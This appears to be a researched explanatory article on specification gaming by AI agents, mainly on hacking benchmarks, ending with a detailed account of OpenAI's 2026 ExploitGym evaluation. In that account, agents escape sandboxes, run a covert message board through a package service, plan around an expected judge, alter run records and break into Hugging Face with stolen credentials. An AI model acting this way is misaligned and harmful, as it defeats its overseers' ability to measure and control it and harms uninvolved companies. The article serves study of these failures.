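# Specification gaming by AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks

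## Cybersecurity benchmarks and specification gaming

A cybersecurity benchmark is a fixed set of hacking exercises that researchers use to measure how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The model works as an agent, sending a command to a computer, reading the output and choosing the next command, often over hundreds of steps. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run them too, because a model that can break into a practice system might help someone break into a real one. Many of the exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, a format taken from competitions between human hackers. The agent passes by obtaining a secret string, called the flag, that the target system's defences should keep hidden.

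Sometimes an agent gets the flag, or a ready-made answer, in a way the testers did not intend. It may find a competitor's write-up on the web or enter a computer unrelated to the exercise. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means doing what a task literally asks for while defeating its purpose. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that agents under test had left their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get answers to a benchmark.

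### The parts of a test

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Stanford University, uses 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024. Each task consists of a short description ("capture the flag" on a named server), some starter files and a scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt passes. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that has common hacking tools and in which the agent should stay for the whole test. The target runs on one or more separate machines in the same closed network, and the agent can reach it only by sending requests. The agent also gets its own copy of the target's files to study, with a dummy flag in place of the real one.

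In one task, the flag is behind a login page that asks for one-time codes. The files contain a username and password, and the program that checks the codes has a bug. An agent that finds the credentials and the bug can log in and read the flag. The scorer compares the submitted string with the correct one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. It also gives the point if the flag appears in the output of one of the agent's commands.

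Zhang and colleagues rated the difficulty of each Cybench task by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the 2024 models solved no task that had taken humans longer than 11 minutes. Many competition tasks become impossible to set up or solve once the competition is over, so the researchers also wrote a solution script for every task and reran the scripts automatically to verify that each task could be solved.

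Flags are easy to score because they are long random strings that nobody would guess by luck and a program can check instantly. But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. Cybench also reuses the flags from the original competitions, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that many of those tasks have solutions online.

### ExploitGym

By 2026 the leading models did well on many of the older benchmarks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., May 2026), a paper by university researchers with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, presented a larger and harder one. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in widely used software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

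The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. This input may only crash the program. The agent has to develop it into an exploit, a working attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. By default, the testers withhold the patch, which would reveal the root cause. They can also turn the target's standard defences on or off. They ran their main experiments with the defences off and a two-hour limit per task.

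ExploitGym's scoring is stricter than Cybench's in two ways. First, the test environment generates a new flag for each target, so no published write-up can contain it (though a published exploit could still help), and stores it where no legitimate request can reach it. Second, obtaining the flag is not enough to count as success. Another AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the tested agent's actions and the files it produced, then decides whether the attack used the given flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

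The judge accepted 157 of the 226 flags captured by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 120 of the 210 captured by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In most of the rejected cases, the agent had come across a neighbouring flaw that was easier to exploit. More rarely, it had concluded that the given flaw would not yield the flag and looked for another. If the scorer had checked only the flag, as Cybench's does, GPT-5.5's result would have been 75 percent higher.

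Unlike Cybench, ExploitGym does not guarantee that every task has a solution. Some real flaws only allow an attacker to crash a program, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that success on such tasks is impossible. They do not have a complete exploit for every task. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by an analyst who had studied the benchmark, reports that they estimated by email that 60 to 70 percent of tasks are solvable with defences off. OpenAI found in August 2026 that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, which leaves 78 percent with at least one. That is higher than the emailed estimate, which may be too low, or some of the correct answers may have used a different flaw. Either way, a substantial number of tasks are probably impossible, and nobody has a reliable list of them.

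### Why testers remove safeguards

Companies normally use filters to block requests for help with hacking, so a test with the filters on mostly measures the filters. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2 percent of cases, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration. Testers who want to measure the model's own abilities therefore arrange with the developer to have the filters turned off. Models still refuse some tasks because of their training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, declined 23.

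OpenAI gives the same reason for its own tests. It wants to estimate the model's maximum ability before release so that it can decide which safeguards the public version needs. The tested agent therefore works under fewer restraints than the product does, so how often it misbehaves in tests is a poor guide to how often the product will.

Whether to allow internet access is harder to decide. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) long allowed it in some of its tests because a capable human attacker would have it too, as AISI's 2026 *Incident Report* explains. In CAISI's own tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, and occasionally to consult documentation or a public database of factored numbers, which is legitimate in a cryptography task. Blocking access may therefore make an agent look weaker than it is, but an agent with an open connection can look up the answers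 and reach real people and companies.

Testers have tried compromises between open internet access and full isolation. OpenAI's ExploitGym sandbox had no direct internet connection and let agents install packages only through an internal service. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites in hacking tests, but keeps coding tests offline. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in the field, but it now wants a specific justification each time it connects an agent to the internet.

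### Purpose, instructions and scorer

Every test has a purpose, which is what the testers want to learn. The agent sees written instructions rather than the purpose itself, and a scorer later checks some observable result. Ideally, the purpose, the instructions and the scorer's check would agree, but in practice they often do not.

In CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, the agent has to attack a server through a known flaw, and the scorer checks for a particular effect, such as the server no longer responding. CAISI ran its own version to test whether models could exploit the flaw. However, its instructions did not state that the agent had to use that flaw, and the scorer could not detect whether it had, so an agent that overloaded the server instead passed.

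The written rules can also be too strict. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench barred agents from looking up any additional information about the flaw, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. A model that followed the rule literally was at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. The Cybench instructions were too lax, with no rule against searching the web for flags.

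The literal task is what the instructions and the scorer require. The intended limits are the bounds the testers meant the agent to respect, whether or not they wrote them down. ExploitGym has one intended limit in writing. According to *Brief notes*, the prompt requires the attack to rely on the given flaw in a meaningful way, and the judge enforces this. Other limits, such as leaving the computers of uninvolved companies alone, can easily go unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention.

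### Specification gaming and its near relations

The usual definition of specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2020). They compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. On a hacking test, an agent games the specification when it satisfies the literal task in a way that defeats the purpose of the test or goes beyond its intended limits.

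Evaluators tend to call specification gaming "cheating". Hamin and Edelman's CAISI post, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They distinguish two forms. In solution contamination, the agent gains access to information that improperly reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring, as with the overloaded server. The definition also covers an agent that breaks a written rule the scorer fails to enforce. Such an agent satisfies only the scored part of the task as written.

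NIST's *Background*, from the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, adds that only the evaluator's intent matters for a measurement's validity, whether or not the model understood that intent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a narrower definition, under which the action must fall outside the task's scope or break an explicit rule. An agent that reads a walkthrough when no rule or scope statement excludes it has cheated by CAISI's standard but perhaps not by AISI's, so the two institutes' counts are not directly comparable. Neither institute's label implies that the model meant to deceive anyone.

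The line between gaming and ingenuity is not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to divide it. The rejected flags on ExploitGym show that the classification depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that finds an easier flaw in the same program has shown real hacking skill, which Wang and colleagues regard as an important finding, but the attempt is useless to a tester who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is.

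Reward hacking, the narrower term, is specification gaming directed at the score or reward that developers use to train or grade a model. Strictly speaking, the term belongs to training, where rewarding successful attempts makes the model more likely to repeat whatever worked. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, also applies the term to evaluations, as does OpenAI. But a model receives no reward for its result in an outside evaluation, as METR concedes in a footnote reproduced in the forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. METR regards the behaviour in evaluations as evidence of habits acquired in training. Specification gaming can also occur when there is no score. For example, an agent asked by an office worker to free up disk space might delete the backups, which fulfils the request only in the literal sense.

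An agent that misunderstands its setting may run the same commands as one that knowingly breaks the rules. For example, an agent might be told that every machine it can reach belongs to the exercise when one belongs to a stranger. If it attacks that machine, it crosses an intended limit because the description it received was wrong. METR does not think misunderstanding explains the cases it saw, because the models showed awareness that users would not want the behaviour and disavowed it when asked. AISI is more cautious, since some of its models described forbidden actions as permitted, which it thinks may reflect genuine confusion. Both draw on what models say about their own conduct, which is weak evidence either way.

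The remaining case is plain failure, in which the agent runs out of time, refuses or gives up, and gets no flag. Wang and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable. That judgement is correct when the task is impossible, but the agent still scores zero, the same as an agent that lacks the skill to solve a task. An unsuccessful attempt at gaming also scores zero. CAISI found that models frequently tried to guess Cybench flags from hints in the task text, always without success, and a table of scores does not reveal these attempts.

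An agent could also game a test of translation or arithmetic, but hacking tests measure the same skill an agent needs to subvert them. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, observe that breaking the test environment can be easier than solving the task. For example, if the sandbox is an average Linux machine, it is easier to break into than a carefully reviewed cryptographic library. They conclude that the environment has to be more secure than whatever the agent is supposed to attack, which is more difficult to achieve as the targets get harder.

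### What gaming does to a score

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 30 are mistakenly impossible because the flag exists but the given vulnerability does not lead to it. No agent can honestly score above 70. The agent being tested can solve 40 tasks.

Now suppose the agent finds a copy of the answers and uses it for 50 of the remaining 60 tasks. The scorer checks only the flags, so the agent scores 90. Only 30 of those 60 tasks were solvable, so at least 20 of the 50 copied answers are for impossible tasks. The pass rate, the share of attempts that the scorer accepts, is 90 percent, but the solve rate, the share accepted without cheating, is still 40 percent. A rival that honestly solves 60 tasks is the better hacker but scores 30 points lower.

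A score of 90 would reveal the cheating if the testers knew that an honest agent could score at most 70. On a benchmark like ExploitGym, they would not know the exact maximum because the number of impossible tasks is an estimate. If the agent had looked up only 25 answers, all to solvable tasks, it would have scored 65, which is plausible for an honest agent. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out that 25 of those points were copied.

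## Earlier examples of specification gaming

Researchers encountered specification gaming long before AI agents were tested on hacking. For years the stories spread mostly by word of mouth, because researchers usually saw a program that exploited a mistake in their experiment as a nuisance, fixed the mistake, and published only the final result. In 2018, many of these stories were written down in two collections.

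*Specification Gaming Examples* is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started in April 2018 with 30 entries. Each entry has a short description and the original source. Anyone can propose a case through a form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries, and Krakovna and colleagues drew on it for the DeepMind article that supplied the usual definition of specification gaming.

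The other collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), contains 32 first-hand stories from a single field, digital evolution, which improves programs or designs by imitating breeding. The computer copies its candidates with random changes, scores each copy with a formula called the fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the highest scorers. Many of the entries in Krakovna's list come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it.

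With either method, designers typically tell the system what they want only through a numerical score, not a description in words. If they forget to include a requirement in the score, that requirement has no effect on what the system learns.

### Gaps in the measure

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI describe what is probably the best-known case, an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than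 human players.

Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so the reward did not require the boat to finish. They also included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

In the block-stacking case, the designers wrote the measure themselves. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to put one Lego brick on top of another. The simplest reward, 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise, would give the arm almost nothing to learn from, because its initial random movements almost never stack them. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, which is known as reward shaping. In one version, the arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers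 to the first brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for stacking it.

The researchers based the grasping reward on the brick's height, reasoning that the brick could only be high enough if the arm was holding it. At one stage, though, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom face without a grasp. The reward didn't require the brick to stay the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Any one of these conditions is easy to forget. In another failed version, the arm held the first brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward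 before the stacking reward began.

Popov and colleagues found these faults while they were still designing the reward, and their trained arm eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials. Correcting a measure does not always work. Peter Krcah, a contributor to Lehman and colleagues' collection, bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the body part that started out lowest, and some of the new creatures improved the score almost tenfold. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they toppled over so that the foot swung into the air. Both designs could score well because neither measure required the creature to push itself off the ground.

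### Errors in the simulator

A measure can also fail because the simulated world does not behave like the real one. In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums that slow the cable. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, and his fitness function favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

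Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no error in the evolutionary program and began to suspect the simulator. Some of the evolved controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the values rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no force and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been disastrous. Feldt had not told the system to keep the forces within the range the simulator could represent, because he did not know that it mattered.

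Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant outside simulations too, because the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption about the system's surroundings, and designers can make false assumptions about the real world as well. They give the hypothetical example of an AI system that manages traffic. Its designers might assume, without thinking about it, that the software behind the road network has no security holes. The designers of a hacking test make much the same assumption about their sandbox.

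### A human judge

One way to avoid writing a measure is to let people judge the behaviour directly. Christiano and colleagues (2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was closer to the goal. A second program learned from the answers to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and the agent trained on those predictions as its reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

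Agents can also game rewards learned from human preferences. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators presumably knew what a grasp was, but they were judging a flat picture in which depth was hard to see, so the reward did not require the hand to actually hold the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators estimate depth.

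According to Krakovna's list, the hand "pretends" to grasp the object to trick the evaluator. That wording suggests an intention, but the behavior can be explained without one. People preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training reinforced whatever movements produced such clips.

The program that predicts people's preferences can also be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to play the table-tennis game Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, so the same volley could go on forever. The early comparisons had captured only part of what people wanted. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, because it reaches situations that the earlier feedback did not cover.

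ExploitGym's AI judge faces a similar difficulty, since its verdict is no better than the record and files it receives.

### The stored answers

The case closest to a hacking benchmark involves GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by digital evolution. A programmer writes tests that a correct program should pass. GenProg makes many altered versions of the faulty program and breeds new versions from those that pass the most tests.

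Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which tests compared the output of each version of a program with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One version had deleted the text files when it ran. The test function awarded full marks when the files were missing, so all the other versions got perfect scores too.

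GenProg had no instruction to preserve the answer files, and nothing prevented a candidate from deleting them. In CAISI's terms, this was grader gaming rather than solution contamination, because the program deleted the answers without using them. An agent that copied them would have exploited the same lack of protection, but its output would have been correct, so inspecting the output alone would not have revealed the copying.

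GenProg also exploited gaps that didn't involve stored answers. When the researchers used it to repair a sorting program and checked only that the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. When they limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

Krakovna and colleagues trace interference with the answers or the score to another common assumption, that an agent's actions cannot affect the specification. Every specification exists somewhere physically, as a file on a computer or a preference in someone's head, and an agent that can reach it may be able to change it. They call such changes reward tampering. They thought the assumption held for an agent in a sandboxed simulator and failed for one acting in the real world. The GenProg case shows that it can also fail in a closed experiment if the program can reach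 the answers.

### What the collections can and cannot show

The collected cases include specification gaming in digital evolution in the 1990s, in reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards and in reinforcement learning from human judgements. These methods differ so much that no particular programming technique or careless laboratory can fully explain it. Formal accounts of reward hacking are attempts at a more general explanation that does not depend on collected cases.

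Each case is also enough on its own to disprove a specific assumption, such as that a brick can only be above a certain height if a robot is holding it. Many of these assumptions look naive once the result is known, and Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias. Krcah wrote his second measure after he had already seen his first one fail.

The collections don't measure how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They did not count the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended, so the 90 stories could have come from a few hundred experiments or a million. They write that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is probably the most common surprise in digital evolution, but this compares it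 only with other surprises and gives no rate per experiment. They suggest surveying practitioners, while noting that the results would depend on what researchers report about their own surprise.

It is unclear whether the collections overstate or understate how common specification gaming is. People are more likely to submit an entertaining failure than a dull success, which makes gaming look more common than it is. But journals expect a report of the final, successful experiment, so many failures never become public. Gaming that nobody notices is also left out. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good for such a hard problem, and the GenProg researchers because perfect scores appeared unexpectedly. A system that gained only a few points in an unintended way would have attracted less attention.

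The two collections are also not independent, because Krakovna's list credits Lehman and colleagues for many of its entries, including the aircraft brakes, the deleted answer files and the empty list. Some details change in the retelling. The DeepMind article describes the reward for the stacking task as the height of the brick's bottom face, but in the original paper the flip exploited a faulty grasping reward, which was one of several components. To measure how often specification gaming occurs, researchers need a defined set of attempts and have to check all of them or a random sample.

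### A capture-the-flag test in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, the safety document for the models o1-preview and o1-mini, describes an early case on a hacking test. OpenAI had tested the models on more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks, with 12 attempts at each. In one attempt, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training was supposed to find and exploit a flaw in software on a separate target system. The target had failed to start because of a bug in the test setup, so the task was impossible to solve as intended.

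The agent could not connect to the target, so it searched the network for it. It found a management interface for the computer running the tests, which was exposed because of a configuration mistake. It used the interface to find the broken target and briefly tried to work out why it had not started. When that failed, it started a new copy of the target through the interface and obtained the flag without exploiting the flaw it was meant to exploit. The scorer required a correct flag, but the agent was also expected, though not told, to attack the target without interfering with the test infrastructure.

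OpenAI called the behaviour benign and comparable to ordinary troubleshooting by a systems administrator. It added that its security had never depended on the boundary that the agent crossed. But it also saw elements of "instrumental convergence and power seeking" in the episode, meaning that when the agent's goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. This describes the steps accurately, but it is weak evidence of a general drive for power, since the agent used the access only for its assigned task, in a single attempt.

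The card also reports that most of the two models' solutions were shortcuts that the original competitions' organisers had not foreseen. One task was designed to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough. OpenAI counted these shortcuts as solutions. Unlike the route through the management interface, they were still attacks on the target itself.

OpenAI said the models' reasoning skills contributed to more frequent reward hacking, but it gave no rate. In December 2024 it reported that it had not observed reward hacking by the finished o1 on its hacking tasks. It had updated its evaluation methods in the meantime, so the change may have come from the model, the tests or chance.

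### From blind search to written limits

The o1-preview episode had a similar outcome to GenProg's deletion of the answer files, but the two systems reached it differently. GenProg made random changes to programs and kept those that scored well. One change happened to delete the files, and no part of the system represented what the files were for. O1-preview found its workaround within one attempt, by working out why it could not connect and trying one fix after another.

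Blind search can nevertheless produce behaviour that looks calculated. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms, small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation he measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The population's speed stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, and a share of these passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking the speed of each line of descent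 in the normal environment.

These organisms had no concept of a test, and they could not know or be told that Ofria wanted them to stay slow. Mutants that happened to stop replicating at the right moment survived, and their descendants inherited the behavior. Ofria could fix the problem only by changing the selection procedure.

Agents built on language models receive their tasks in words and can often state what their testers would not want. METR, for instance, found that models disavowed their own cheating. Testers can therefore state a limit in the instructions as well as build it into the scorer. If an agent then breaks the limit, they cannot attribute the violation to a missing instruction. In 2025, some agents told to win a chess game against a stronger program tampered with the game instead. Researchers can run such a test with and without an explicit ban on tampering.

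A language model that can restate a limit may not have learned to respect it. Language models still undergo reinforcement learning, as earlier systems did, and OpenAI (2024) reports using it at large scale to teach its o1 models to reason. A loophole in a training task can therefore reinforce unwanted behaviour, much as the targets in the lagoon did. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the problem to grow as algorithms became more capable, because a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and arrive at something close to the intended solution, while a stronger one finds the loophole. They concluded that designers would have to specify tasks more accurately as algorithms improved.

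## The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models at once. It launched tens of thousands of agents, many with budgets large enough to work for days. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running page of findings, calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

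Most of the public information comes from two reports dated 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from METR. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to each other. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. OpenAI set the period under investigation and had the right to remove confidential information.

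### What the agents were told

Every agent began with an ordinary ExploitGym task. According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the given flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail. This limit on method was written down, unlike the limit the o1-preview agent had crossed. It also implied a limit on where the agent could go, since breaking into another company's servers does not exploit a flaw in the target.

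OpenAI had switched off the filters that protect its products, as is usual in hacking tests. The model behind most of the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI calls it IM1 and METR calls it HPIM. OpenAI had trained IM1 to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also took part.

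### The intended isolation

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Each had its own container, a closed-off software environment, with no direct internet connection and no channel to other agents. But all the agents installed software through the same package service on OpenAI's network, so their isolation depended on that service. It fetched public packages from the internet and kept copies, and an agent could see from those copies what others had requested. METR understands that the service's makers did not design it to keep users apart.

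This arrangement had already failed once. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had worked out how to make the service send requests to the internet for them. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service.

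An internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board. They advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in only after this outage. It took the service offline, closed the security holes it knew about and had a new copy running on 6 July. Replacing the service also erased the messages.

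OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents still shared one package service, which was still connected to the internet.

### The message board returns

Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents used a flaw in the package service, unknown to its makers, to reach a public bug-tracking site. By late afternoon some agents were exchanging messages through the service again, using a different method than in May.

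The board that most of them came to use started at about 23:00 that evening, when an agent left a message asking for ideas. The agent had worked on its task for hours and concluded that it was impossible, because the program threw away the only output the flaw could affect. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same package service, some of them perhaps on the same task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

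ExploitGym generates a new flag for each target, but the benchmark's code is public. Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the flags could be calculated from published material. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. Less than a day after the board started, its users could produce the correct flag for any task.

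### A scorer that did not exist

An agent could have submitted its calculated flag at this point and passed, but the agents on the board believed this would fail. Some had read the ExploitGym paper online and expected OpenAI to use the judge it describes, which rejects flags obtained by any means other than the given flaw.

OpenAI's in-house version of the benchmark had no judge, and its scorer checked only the flag. The agents' mistake is understandable, because their instructions also warned that other methods would fail. METR bases its statements about what the agents "believed" on the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, which the investigators could read in its original form. On this point the reasoning and the messages are consistent, and the agents' behaviour over the next four days would make little sense if they had believed otherwise.

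The agents even came to see the calculated flags as a danger, because they expected a judge to look for the first place where the flag appeared in a transcript. They reasoned that an agent that had seen its calculated flag could no longer pass with a legitimate-looking attack. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

From 9 July the agents on the board put most of their effort into getting past this imagined judge. The founder gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. That agent became the main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed the work on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

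Some groups tried to swap their targets for easier versions in which the given flaw did lead to the flag. They built these for many tasks and got them into the package service's store, but METR never saw one replace a real target, and OpenAI found no evidence that any test had run one. Other groups tried to learn how the scorer worked. An agent normally learns nothing about scoring because it happens after the run ends, so some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had finished. This could not help the agents that did it and might have ruined their own attempts. Some agents also tried to alter the record of their own runs, and METR found small test alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed.

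None of this produced a general way past the expected judge by 13 July, when METR's period of investigation ends.

### From outside services to Hugging Face

The agents had meanwhile begun to search outside OpenAI. On the morning of 9 July, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions found a public application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running for CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agent took control of the customer's container but found no solutions there. Other agents later used the container as a relay to reach the internet. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company's platform "was not compromised in any way" and that the customer had left the application open for anyone to run code in. OpenAI's account agrees with this.

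On the same morning, the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at CyberGym. It asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid sets, all with permission to make changes, while METR mentions only two that worked. For the rest of the day, agents tried to open accounts and applied for access to private datasets. The owners approved a few requests, and Hugging Face turned some agents away as bots.

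Until about 04:40 on 11 July, the agents had misused other people's accounts but had not broken into Hugging Face's own systems. Then an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's servers disclose internal files, including credentials for the live service. A second agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR thinks they mainly hoped to find clues about the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions.

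Shortly after 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. By around midnight agents had full control of one machine, and early on 12 July they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's wider infrastructure. OpenAI says they got from the first server to this stage in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but it does not know which. The remaining agents continued, with less activity on the board. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file on 12 July, entered Hugging Face's internal network that evening and copied source code from it in the early hours of 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out later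 that day. Some of the agents attributed the resulting errors to maintenance or an overloaded server and waited for the service to recover.

### The scale of the incident

METR counts about 1,200 agents that took part in the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the attack's height, roughly 60 percent of the messages and files were about it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined it, some perhaps only briefly. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the intruders took between 9 and 13 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

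These numbers cover only the agents that found the board, which were a minority. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents that OpenAI launched used it. The 90 percent figure therefore shows how readily agents joined in once they were in contact with others that were already attacking, not how often an agent on ExploitGym would attack an outside company.

Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model and 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model. The split also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started and how long it let them run, so these shares alone do not show how likely each model is to attack. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the attack on a different Hugging Face server and ran code there, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

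METR's number for the message board comes from a plain text search of transcripts and is fairly reliable. Deciding who took part in the attack, or what a group of agents was trying to do, required interpreting transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. The investigators left most of that reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. These reading agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. METR also had only slightly over 90 percent of the relevant activity. The order of the main events is more certain, because OpenAI's server logs and METR's transcripts give the same times for most of them.

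### What the agents accessed

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for the live site and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials for the company's internal network, databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform. They downloaded four private code repositories, parts of some private datasets and two private archives of benchmark material.

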